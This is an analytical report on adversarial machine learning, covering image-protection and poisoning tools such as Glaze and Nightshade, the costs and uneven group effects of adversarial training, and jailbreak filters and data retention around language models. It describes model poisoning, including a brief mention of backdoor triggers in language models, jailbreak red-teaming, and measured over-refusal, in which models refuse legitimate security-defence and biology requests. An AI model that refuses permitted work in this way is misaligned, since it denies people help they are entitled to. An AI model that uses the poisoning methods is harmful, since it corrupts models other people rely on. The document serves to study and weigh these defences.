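### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists have a related problem with text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. A mimic can imitate a living artist by fine-tuning a free model such as Stable Diffusion, which means training it a little further on that artist's work. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that this can take as few as 20 pictures and 18.3 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card. Several of the researchers had worked on Fawkes, and they built the Glaze tool with professional artists who had approached them.

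Fawkes did poorly at protecting art. A face-recognition map records little besides identity, but an image generator has to reproduce the whole scene, so its map also records objects, colours and layout. If an alteration shifts all of these at once, most of the change is in features other than style. Glaze therefore uses another program to redo the artist's picture in a different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then alters the original so that its position on the map moves towards that of the redone version. Both show the same scene, so nearly all of the movement is in style. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures learns the wrong style and associates it with the artist's name.

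More than 1,100 artists took part in the evaluation of Glaze. When an image generator trained on unprotected pictures, the artists rated its copying a failure less than 5% of the time. With Glaze, that rose to 93%. It was still 87% when only a quarter of an artist's work was protected, and above 85% against the countermeasures the team tried. The ratings covered copies of 13 artists, only four of them living.

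Shan and colleagues also answered the case against Fawkes. They hardened the mimic's model, as Radiya-Dixit and her co-authors had done with face recognition, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time. They argue that a face-recognition system only has to get the name right, so weakening the alteration can be enough to restore the correct answer. A generator's output varies continuously, so a weakened alteration still produces an odd blend of styles, and hardening the model further makes its pictures worse. This is a good explanation of why hardening works less well on art, but it does not answer the point that the mimic can wait, and they concede that a future countermeasure might expose pictures that Glaze protects today.

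Nightshade is aimed at the companies that build image generators and is meant to deter scrapers that ignore requests to leave a site alone. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observe in *Nightshade* that a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures may have seen relatively few of any one thing. In a widely used set of 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%. An attacker who wants to spoil only what a model learns about dogs therefore has to outweigh only the dog pictures.

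Nightshade takes a correctly captioned picture of a dog and alters it so that a model represents it as a cat. People still see a dog, but a model trained on the picture learns to associate the word "dog" with cats. The researchers added altered pictures to 100,000 ordinary ones and used the mixture to update three existing models. They also trained a fourth from scratch. About 100 altered pictures were enough to take over one word, and 50 gave a success rate of 70% to 80%. In one case a model produced cows when asked for cars. Spoiling "fantasy art" also spoiled "dragon" and the name of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan. After 250 attacks on different words, one model could no longer generate meaningful pictures of anything.

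The number of altered pictures needed depends on how many unaltered ones they compete with. In the model trained from scratch, the number rose in proportion and was about 2% of the unaltered pictures related to the word, or some 45 for a typical word with 2,260. The large commercial-scale models had learned each word from an average of 986,000 pictures. If the same 2% held for a company that retrained such a model from the beginning, artists would need nearly 20,000 altered pictures per word. This rough extrapolation suggests that Nightshade threatens updates to existing models more than complete rebuilds. When Souly and colleagues poisoned language models, the number of poisoned examples needed did not grow in this way, probably because their trigger was a rare phrase with no unaltered examples to outweigh.

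The experiments also put every altered picture into the training set. In practice a scraper would miss many of them, so Nightshade was designed to work with fewer.

### Tests of the artists' tools

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze, which had been public for a little over a year, and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the face-recognition study.

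The researchers chose five historical and five living artists. For each artist, they protected 18 pictures, then fine-tuned one model on the protected versions and another on the originals. They used each model to generate pictures of the same ten subjects. Five paid online workers compared every pair of results, in separate rounds for quality and for closeness to the artist's style. The score is the share of votes for the picture from the model trained on protected art. It is about 50% if the protection does nothing, because workers cannot tell the two pictures apart, and near zero if the protection works perfectly. Each artist received 50 votes in a round, so a score of 40% means 20 votes.

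Mimicry scored 30% against Glaze even when the researchers made no attempt to defeat the protection. They calculated that its makers' own results implied 10% at most. They traced the gap to small differences between the makers' training set-up and the common one used in the study, either of which a mimic could use. When the researchers prepared the pictures with ordinary image tools, the best method had a median score above 40% against all three protections. It did about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%). The comparison mattered because Glaze's makers had dismissed an earlier attack partly by saying it had little effect on artists the model did not already know.

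The tools protected some artists much better than others. They worked best for those whose style the model could hardly copy even from unprotected pictures, and artists could not check whether they were among them.

Glaze's makers asked artists whether a copy had failed, while Hönig and colleagues later asked members of the public which of two pictures they preferred. Artists notice flaws that other people miss, so some of the disagreement may come from who was asked. Hönig and colleagues had wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. They argue that the public's opinion matters anyway because the public buys the art, which seems right for an illustrator who sells to ordinary customers.

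Hönig and colleagues told the makers before publishing, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which protects against the particular methods in the study. People also disagreed about whether the study should have been published. The update does not protect pictures that scrapers have already copied, so artists who used an earlier version are in the same position as the early users of Fawkes. Hönig and colleagues add that nothing prevents a mimic from adapting to the new version too.

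Foerster and co-workers extended the problem to Nightshade in 2025 with LightShed. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed can detect protection from Glaze or a Nightshade-like tool in a picture and remove most of it. It succeeds because the alterations these tools make are too similar to one another, and the paper also explores less regular designs. LightShed needed a model trained for the purpose, but general-purpose models were enough by February 2026, judging by the title of *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026).

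Other work in 2026 has tried to make protection fairer. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) describes a small model that predicts how well an alteration will protect a given picture, nearly as accurately as a full test in which someone fine-tunes a generator on it. The tool then applies stronger alterations to pictures that are hard to protect and weaker ones to the rest, so that more pictures pass the test for the same amount of visible change. This gives artists a check they had lacked. But a prediction based on today's generators is a poor guide to next year's, and people who train generators can still adapt after a picture is published.

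### Who pays for imperfect protection

People who alter their pictures for protection have to do the computing themselves. Glaze takes 1.2 minutes a picture on a good graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. An artist without a graphics card would need nearly two and a half hours to protect 20 pictures, while a mimic needs 18 minutes to fine-tune a model on them. Nightshade takes 94 seconds a picture on a graphics card, so making the 100 pictures that corrupt a model's response to one word takes more than two and a half hours. Newer methods are faster. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) mentions FastProtect, which does part of the calculation in advance.

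The work is also divided unevenly between people who protect pictures and people who undo the protection. People had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023. If a tenth of those downloads led to someone protecting 20 pictures on an ordinary processor, those users together used about 180,000 hours of computing time. Someone who builds a program to undo the protection does most of the work once, and can then use the program on every picture or give it away.

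Users also lose image quality, though many artists accept this. Over 92% of those in the Glaze survey would post pictures altered at the standard setting, and a third would do so even when the alteration was plainly visible. More than 80% said they already used watermarks or low-resolution copies. One artist wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection," a trade that makes sense only if the protection works.

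False assurance does more harm, and how much depends on what the user would otherwise have done. In the Glaze survey, 95% of artists posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or take work down because of AI. If the tool fails, an artist who would have posted anyway loses an evening of computing and a little image quality. Those who had planned to cut back could lose much more, because the tool may have persuaded them to post pictures that scrapers could not have reached offline. Hönig and colleagues make this point about artists, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make it about people who would otherwise never have posted their faces.

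Glaze's makers say they have told users repeatedly, on the website and by email, that it is not a permanent solution. They also point out that artists who stay offline lose income, since they find customers by showing their work. Of the artists who expected to post less of their work online, 55% thought it would significantly affect their careers. An artist who understands the warning may reasonably prefer weak protection to not showing her work. But she needs to know how weak it is, and the makers' figures for Glaze were much more encouraging than the independent ones.

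Another argument for these tools is that, even if they are easy to beat, they could deter some people by making copying more trouble. How well this works depends on who is copying.

Altering one's pictures is a weak defence against face recognition. The collector would replace its model every few years anyway, so it loses almost nothing by waiting, and a company that builds its business on scraped faces will not give up because it needs a second model for 2% of its pictures. The delay may help someone who is hiding from a stalker this year, but it is not reliable protection, because a stalker can also keep a photograph and try again later.

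The delay is more useful to artists than to people protecting their faces, because a face does not go out of date as an artist's style can. An illustrator loses commissions while copies compete with her, and copies of what she painted ten years ago may hurt her less. In the Glaze survey, 81% of artists said that their style had changed over their careers, and half of those worried less about theft of their old styles. Many mimics are hobbyists, and some would presumably abandon an artist whose pictures gave poor results. Fewer will do so as tools for removing protection become easier to download and use.

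Of these tools, Nightshade relies most openly on deterrence. Its makers hope that companies will pay for pictures rather than risk scraping them. Suppose, using invented prices, that a company wants 10,000 fantasy paintings. Licences at $5 each would cost $50,000, while scraping the paintings and checking each one for a cent would cost $100, a saving of $49,900. If a spoiled update costs $200,000 to repair, scraping remains cheaper until the chance of damage reaches about 25%. The same reasoning applies at other prices. A reliable detector lowers the chance of damage and so removes the reason to buy licences, which makes LightShed a bigger threat to Nightshade than its effect on any single picture would suggest. A company that cannot be sure its detector catches the latest version of Nightshade still has some reason to pay.

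When Nightshade does work, it harms the scraper's customers as well as the scraper. Shan and colleagues contrast it with Glaze, which interferes with one mimic's private copy of a model, while Nightshade changes the model for everyone. A shopkeeper who scraped nothing may pay for a picture of a dog and get a cat. Artists may answer that the product she bought was made from their unpaid work, and that they want customers' complaints to put pressure on the scraper.

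The tools' makers and their critics agree that long-term protection will have to come mainly from the law. Shan and colleagues present Glaze as protection until "longer term (legal, regulatory) efforts take hold". They admit that it does little for established artists whose paintings scrapers had already collected when it came out in March 2023. They write that these artists must rely on art sites' opt-out and removal options. Scrapers ignored such requests often enough that some of the same researchers built Nightshade.

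## What robust training costs, and which groups lose accuracy

The makers of Glaze noticed that hardening an image generator against altered pictures makes its own pictures worse. Hardening a face-recognition gate or a car's camera involves a similar trade-off. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training and corrects its mistakes on the attacked examples. This takes much more computing than standard training, and the finished model tends to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Those extra mistakes may affect some people much more than others.

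### Attacking a model in order to train it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is its correct label. The model's weights are θ, δ is the perturbation, and S is the set of perturbations that the developer wants the model to withstand. The loss, L, grows as the model's answer gets further from y, and E is the average over all the inputs the model might receive. The inner part (max) is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer part (min) is the developer's problem of finding the weights that keep the average of that loss as low as possible.

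For images, S often contains every perturbation that changes no colour value by more than 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. One round of training then goes as follows, using the settings from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

1. The program takes a picture and changes its colour values at random, within the limit.
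2. It runs the model on the result and works backwards to find out, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. It moves every value 2 steps in the harmful direction and pulls back any value that has gone more than 8 steps from the original.
4. It repeats the second and third steps nine more times.
5. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture.

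During the attack, a colour value of 100 might start at 103 and go to 105, 107 and then 108, where the limit stops it. Ordinary training runs the unaltered picture through the model and back once, then corrects the weights. The attack adds ten more runs through the model and back. These runs take a little less computation because they don't correct the weights, which is probably why Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a round at nine times the ordinary amount and not eleven.

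Robust models also need to be larger, as Mądry and colleagues found, and benefit from more data. The standard test is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model for it on 300 million artificial pictures, which took more than 10²¹ calculations. By a rule of thumb in the same paper, that is at least a fortieth of the roughly 4 × 10²² calculations used to train the small language model Llama 7B.

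Developers can reduce the computation robust training needs by generating attacks in one step instead of ten. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the two approaches on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes. Against the smallest perturbations, accuracy on attacked images was 22.9% with an improved one-step method and 23.8% with the ten-step method. Against the largest, accuracy was 0% with an older one-step method, 3.5% with the improved one and 4.1% with the ten-step method.

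### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a fairly simple setting a model cannot have both the best possible accuracy on ordinary inputs and the best possible robustness. They argued that robust models learn to rely on different features. A robust version of the bank's fraud check, for example, would have to rely less on its 1,000 weak signals and more on a few strong ones that are harder to shift, so it would lose information the weak signals gave about payments nobody has tampered with. One benefit is that the features robust models use tend to match what people see in a picture.

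RobustBench, a public ranking, gives two figures for each model on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures the model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a standard set of attacks. A normally trained model scores 94.8% and 0%, Mądry and colleagues' model scores 87.1% and 44.0%, and the best model by Bartoldson and colleagues scores 93.7% and 73.7%. The loss of ordinary accuracy seems to have shrunk from nearly eight percentage points to about one.

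That comparison understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the robust model is much larger than the normal one and was trained on 300 million extra pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the ranking with several kinds of normal model. The best normal model classifies 99.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. An operator who uses the best robust model gets 6.3 mistakes per hundred pictures rather than 0.5, about 12 times as many.

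Bunzel also compared each robust model with a normal one. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. These figures are approximate because about half the comparisons used models of similar but not identical design. Among exact matches alone, the CIFAR-100 loss was 14.0 points. The newest robust model in the ranking dated from 2024, so 2026 methods might do better.

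More computing alone is unlikely to close the gap in robustness between models and people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about what people scored in the team's small study, because some attacks change a picture so much that people no longer agree with its label.

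Operators can, however, recover some of the lost accuracy by spending more on computing. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method in the RobustBench ranking, combines a robust model with an ordinary one and scores 95.2% on ordinary pictures and 69.7% on attacked ones. The operator pays to run two networks, and the people the system judges suffer fewer mistakes.

Bunzel complains that papers on robustness seldom report a normal model's accuracy, so an organisation can't judge what it would lose by adopting a defence. He measures that loss in misclassifications, annoyed users and lost revenue, and compares a two-point drop in accuracy to an insurance premium. When the model controls the gate at an office block, the landlord chooses the defence, but couriers and cleaners bear some of the extra errors.

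### Why cats lose more than cars

An average accuracy loss of several points can hide much larger losses in particular classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training and counted the errors in each class. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a shortage of examples can't explain differences between classes. Every attack on the normally trained network succeeded in every class.

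| Class | Errors on ordinary pictures, normal training | Errors on ordinary pictures, adversarial training | Errors on attacked pictures, adversarial training | Share of attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 58% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 33% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 6% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 5% |

Cats lost the most accuracy and gained the least protection. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows the share of pictures attackers must alter before adversarial training reduces total errors. That share is loss ÷ (loss + gain). For cats, the loss is 34.8 − 11.3 = 23.5 points and the gain is 100 − 82.7 = 17.3 points, so the threshold is 58% of cat pictures. For cars, it is 6%.

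This calculation weights all errors equally. An operator that loses much more from a successful attack than from a wrong refusal would harden its model even if a far smaller share of inputs were attacks, though the people wrongly refused might well disagree with that decision.

Whether the loss is uneven also depends on how one measures it. Adversarial training increased errors on cars 3.4-fold and errors on cats 3.1-fold, so cars did slightly worse in proportion. But it caused 235 extra mistakes per thousand cats and 43 per thousand cars, and if the classes were groups of people, they would notice the number of extra mistakes rather than the proportional increase.

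Xu and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two classes, that robust training favours the class that varies less. In an invented example, a model sorts pictures by a single score. Cars score around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and cats score around +2 with a standard deviation of 2. With equal numbers of both, the cut-off that makes the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.9% of the cars and 12.1% of the cats.

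Now suppose an attacker can move any score by 1. The developer has to treat each car as if it scored 1 higher and each cat as if it scored 1 lower, which moves the centres to −1 and +1. The best cut-off becomes +0.24. On unattacked pictures, this cut-off misreads 1.3% of the cars but 18.9% of the cats. The cars' scores are packed closely together, so a cut-off near them would misread many cars. Placing it among the more scattered cats causes fewer errors overall.

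In the real experiment, errors rose for cars as well, so this argument explains only why the gap widens. Similar gaps appeared with another network design, another image dataset and other defences.

They also reduced the gap with a method called Fair Robust Learning, which starts from a robust model and checks each class on pictures held back from training. It then gives more weight to classes that do much worse than average, or trains them against larger perturbations. Extra weight alone cut the worst class's ordinary error by about 11 points, to 22.5%, while the average rose by half a point, to 16.0%. Using both cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%, with an average ordinary error of 17.0%.

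*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, cites a study that found a larger trade-off, in which giving more weight to weak classes made the model worse overall. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes some of the many refinements proposed since, including methods that choose a different attack strength for each class or concentrate on whichever class is doing worst. *FERD* (2025) still calls large differences between classes an inevitable result of raising overall robustness. Xu's results suggest that this claim is too strong, since the size of the difference depended heavily on what the developer chose to minimise.

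### From classes to groups of people

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, asked whether some groups of people are easier targets than others. They measured how far each input lies from the model's decision boundary, the point at which its answer changes. For a group P and an attacker who can move an input by a distance τ, they define robustness bias as

RB(P, τ) = | Pr(d > τ, inside P) − Pr(d > τ, outside P) |

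where d is the input's distance from the boundary, Pr is the share of inputs, and only inputs that the model reads correctly count. If 30% of one group's pictures are out of the attacker's reach and 70% of everyone else's are, the bias is 0.4. The model may still have read every picture correctly, so a check of its accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Nanda and colleagues trained six networks to sort faces into five age bands, using UTKFace, a collection of about 23,700 pictures labelled by race, gender and age. In all six, pictures labelled "black" tended to lie closer to the decision boundary than the rest, and those labelled "asian" further away. In another collection, Adience, a simple model showed little difference between men and women. The researchers point out that noise in an image can also change a model's answer, so a group near the boundary is at risk even when nobody attacks.

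The direction of these differences is better established than their size. Nobody can calculate d exactly for a deep network, so the paper estimates it by attacking the model and by adding random noise to its inputs. For the face pictures, the two methods agreed about three times in four on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest. The paper presents the differences between races mainly as graphs. It acknowledges that guessing age from a face is a flawed task and that its labels for race are crude.

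Some of the bias came from pretraining. Five of the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, and they already showed differences between groups after one pass through the face images. These differences could persist to the end of training. An operator that buys a general-purpose model and adapts it may therefore acquire a weakness that it could not detect from its own data.

Nanda and colleagues trained their networks normally, so their results show that some groups can be easier to attack, but not that adversarial training reduces accuracy more for those groups. Xu and colleagues did show that adversarial training reduces accuracy unequally, but for images of cats and cars. They suggest that an adversarially trained face-recognition system might protect ethnic communities unequally, but did not test this. The inference is plausible, because a group whose faces a model already has trouble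 telling apart could fare worse, as the cats did.

Neither study measured a system in use, so a claim that hardening made a particular gate worse for Black visitors would need evidence from that gate. The benefit is also uncertain, because the guarantee covers only the perturbations in S. The people who attacked ID.me's face checks used masks, wigs and deepfakes, which change an image far more than a limit of 8 steps per colour value allows. An operator could therefore lose accuracy every day to resist an attack that few intruders would try.

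### How an average hides the loss

In an invented example of this effect, 2,000 people arrive at the office gate each morning, 90% from one group and 10% from another, and the gate wrongly refuses 5% of each group. After the landlord hardens the model, the gate wrongly refuses 8% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller. The vendor reports the average, which is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 20% = 9.2%.

| Group | People | Refused before | Refused after |
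|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 1,800 | 90 | 144 |
| Smaller | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 100 | 184 |

The reported error rises by 4.2 points, but the smaller group's error rises by 15 points. That group makes up a tenth of the people and receives 30 of the 84 extra refusals. If refusals are random within each group, someone in the smaller group who used to be refused about once a month is now refused once a week. In practice, the same few people would probably be refused repeatedly.

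Suppose the vendor also has a version of the model with error rates of 9% for the larger group and 12% for the smaller one. Its average error rate is 9.3%, compared with 9.2% for the other version, so a vendor that chooses by average will reject it. Each morning it would refuse 18 more people in the larger group than the other version does, and 16 fewer in the smaller one. Choosing between the two is a decision about fairness, but a vendor that looks only at averages would make it without noticing.

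### Who sets the level

Developers choose S, which sets how strong an attack the model should withstand. Many methods also let them choose how much weight to give robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested one such method, TRADES, at two robustness weights, one six times the other. The higher weight cut the average error rate under attack from 57.7% to 49.3%. On ordinary pictures, it raised the average error rate from 14.6% to 19.6% and the worst class's from 31.2% to 39.1%.

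The vendor of a product like the gate would normally fix this setting before the landlord sees it. The landlord can ask for a different setting or buy from another vendor, and a large tenant can complain to the landlord. A courier has less information than a chatbot user whose harmless request is refused, since she sees only that the gate stayed shut. She can't tell whether adversarial training was the cause, because only the vendor can run the models trained with and without it on the same faces.

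An outside auditor would have trouble too. According to *GF-Score* (2026), most remedies for uneven robustness change how a developer trains a model and offer no way to check one already in use. The paper proposes a score that can be computed without retraining or attacking the model. But it measures robustness class by class, and to compare races or age groups, an auditor would also need to know the race or age of the people in the pictures. Operators often don't record this, and collecting it would add to the surveillance.

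Regulators could require vendors to report each group's error rate before and after hardening, although rules that demand robustness, such as those in the EU's AI Act, may also give vendors a reason to harden their models more. Nanda and colleagues think developers should work out remedies together with the people who have a stake in a particular system, and those people would need the same figures. Bunzel asks researchers to publish a model's overall accuracy before and after hardening, and a vendor that tests on labelled faces could do the same for each group.

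## Filters, identity checks and data retention around language models

The developer of a chatbot can train it to refuse dangerous requests, much as the vendor of a face-recognition gate can train its model on pictures altered to fool it, but this training alone stops too few attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of Anthropic's Claude models refused 14% of new jailbreaks when it relied only on its training, and that adding separate filters raised the share refused to more than 95%. Large developers have since added other defences, including stored records of what customers type and identity checks for the riskiest work, and most of the people who encounter these defences have never tried to jailbreak a model.

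### How a filter works

In the design by Sharma and colleagues, one filter checks each request before the model answers, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Both filters are language models that Anthropic trained only for this task. After each token (a word or part of one), the second filter estimates the probability that the whole answer is harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a fixed threshold.

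Anthropic's staff define what counts as harmful in a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the list forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry. A language model then writes many example requests and answers on both kinds of subject, and Anthropic trains the filters on these. The permitted examples help limit over-refusal, since a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry might block all chemistry.

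Suppose a filter gives a pharmacist's question about a fatal dose a risk score of 0.60, and a poisoner's more carefully worded version 0.55. A threshold of 0.50 blocks both, and a threshold of 0.65 lets both through. No threshold blocks only the poisoner. A better filter would score them more accurately, but as long as the scores of good and bad requests overlap, the operator has to choose between more missed abuse and more over-refusal. The operator has reasons to lean towards refusal, because a successful jailbreak can make the news and some state laws encourage caution, while a pharmacist who gives up usually goes unnoticed.

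### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

Malicious requests are so rare that even an accurate filter blocks more legitimate requests than malicious ones. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests, 1,000 of them malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so it blocks 950 malicious requests and 99,990 legitimate ones.

| Requests | Total | Blocked | Let through |
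|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 9,999,000 | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

The filter stops 950 bad requests and about 100,000 good ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it blocks is malicious. If a higher threshold caught only 80% of the malicious requests but wrongly blocked only 0.1% of the others, the filter would stop 800 bad requests and about 10,000 good ones. The operator would miss 150 more malicious requests and block about 90,000 fewer legitimate ones, or 600 fewer for each extra miss. That change is worthwhile if the malicious users want insulting poems, but probably not if they want to make nerve agents.

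### What the filters cost, by Anthropic's own measurements

Sharma and colleagues found that their filters raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The same rise in the refusal rate would mean 38,000 more refusals on the hypothetical service.

Those figures are for a later version of the filters. Anthropic had invited 405 testers to attack an early version, and in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours none of them found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. But the early version refused substantially more requests. The later version was tested with automated attacks, so the study did not show that a single filter could be as hard to break as the early version while refusing as few requests as the later one.

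*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computing. A simple check sends about 5.5% of traffic to a single filter, which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The check adds almost no computing because it is a small calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing. The whole system needs 3.5% of the computing that the older filters used. If those still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the new system adds less than 1%.

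Anthropic ran the new system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but their side-by-side comparison of all their systems gives 0.073% for the older design and 0.038% for a design that runs the full filter on everything and uses more computing. The new system improves more clearly on computing and resistance to attack. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one.

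The 0.05% refusal rate includes requests that the filter was right to refuse. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so customers also meet refusals from the model itself and from any other filters. The average can also be low when refusals fall mostly on one group, as they did at the office gate. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the check that needs little computation flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the filters they compared it with. Suppose that 10,000 of the invented service's 10 million requests come from working biologists. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals. If half of those fell on the biologists, the system would refuse a quarter of their requests, while the overall rate would still be 0.05%.

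### Security, biology and medicine

Outside researchers have mostly measured refusals by the models themselves, not by separate filters, though customers usually can't tell which one refused them. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 legitimate requests from an American college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, counting vague answers as refusals. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.5%.

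The models most often refused requests about the work that mattered most in the competition. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weak points before an intruder finds them) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs.

The models were more likely to refuse students who explained that they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those mentions and asked again, refusals of the same requests fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models learn to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. Judging by the overall rates, only about 6% of requests contained such a mention, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

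Newer models may behave differently, but many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). One reason is that attackers and defenders often need the same help. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private program for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine testing or the start of a break-in. It proposes rating each request on five properties instead of guessing at intent. These include how much the request would contribute to an attack and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing, so the decision takes the base rate of legitimate use into account.

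Counting refusals alone can also mislead, because a model that refuses nothing would get a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, therefore has a separate set of 15 prompts with no legitimate purpose. A well-behaved model should refuse at least 95% of these. The test counts answers blocked by a provider's filter as refusals, which is how a biologist would experience them.

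In medicine, refusals seem to be a small problem compared with wrong answers, even in languages that developers have neglected. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages, with two experts checking each translation. GPT-4o refused none of 400 open-ended questions in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. Three newer or smaller models, including GPT-5.4, almost never refused in any language. On multiple-choice and similar questions, however, the average accuracy of 14 models was 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Accuracy fell far less for the five commercial models than for the other nine.

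These were mostly standard test questions, which seldom resemble abuse the way the pharmacist's question does. They also provide little evidence about separate filters. Sharma and colleagues trained their filters on some translated examples, but an average over all of Claude.ai's traffic would not reveal a high refusal rate among the few people who write to it in Zulu.

### Keeping customers' requests

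An attacker whom the filter stops 95% of the time can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, he would have about an even chance of at least one success in 14 attempts. An operator that keeps records can notice the repeated failures and close his account, which it couldn't do if it discarded each request after analysing it.

Many businesses had bought zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms wanted it because their requests contain other people's confidential information. Anthropic stopped offering it for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, and instead kept requests and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic said the change did not affect people on its consumer plans, because it already retained what they typed.

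Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and that no single task need look alarming. Some cases involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without a record of normal use. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission and did not introduce the data retention rule to do so.

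It also concedes that many customers, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult to use models with data retention". Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. She attributes this partly to EU data-protection law, which allows personal data to be stored only for a lawful reason and a limited time.

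OpenAI, a competitor, then offered a way round the problem. Its system, described in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the text. The text can stay on the customer's own equipment, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls. Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Automated systems will still search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but the records can stay in the customer's cloud account, and no Anthropic employee has to read them.

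Anthropic does not charge for the scheme, but customers who store their own records pay their cloud provider for the space. The customer also receives the warnings, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already employs people for this, but a small clinic probably does not. The arrangement suits cases in which a thief has stolen a customer's password. It is less suited to attacks by the customer, who would then receive the warning, and Anthropic would presumably have to rely on its filters and on its choice of whom to admit.

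The 30-day rule is still the default, despite the title of Willing's article. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applied to Fable 5 and its two successors in late November. Eligible organisations could use these models with zero retention while they waited for the new scheme, but only temporarily and for their own internal applications, and Anthropic could withdraw the option. Anthropic's filters still screened their requests as they came in.

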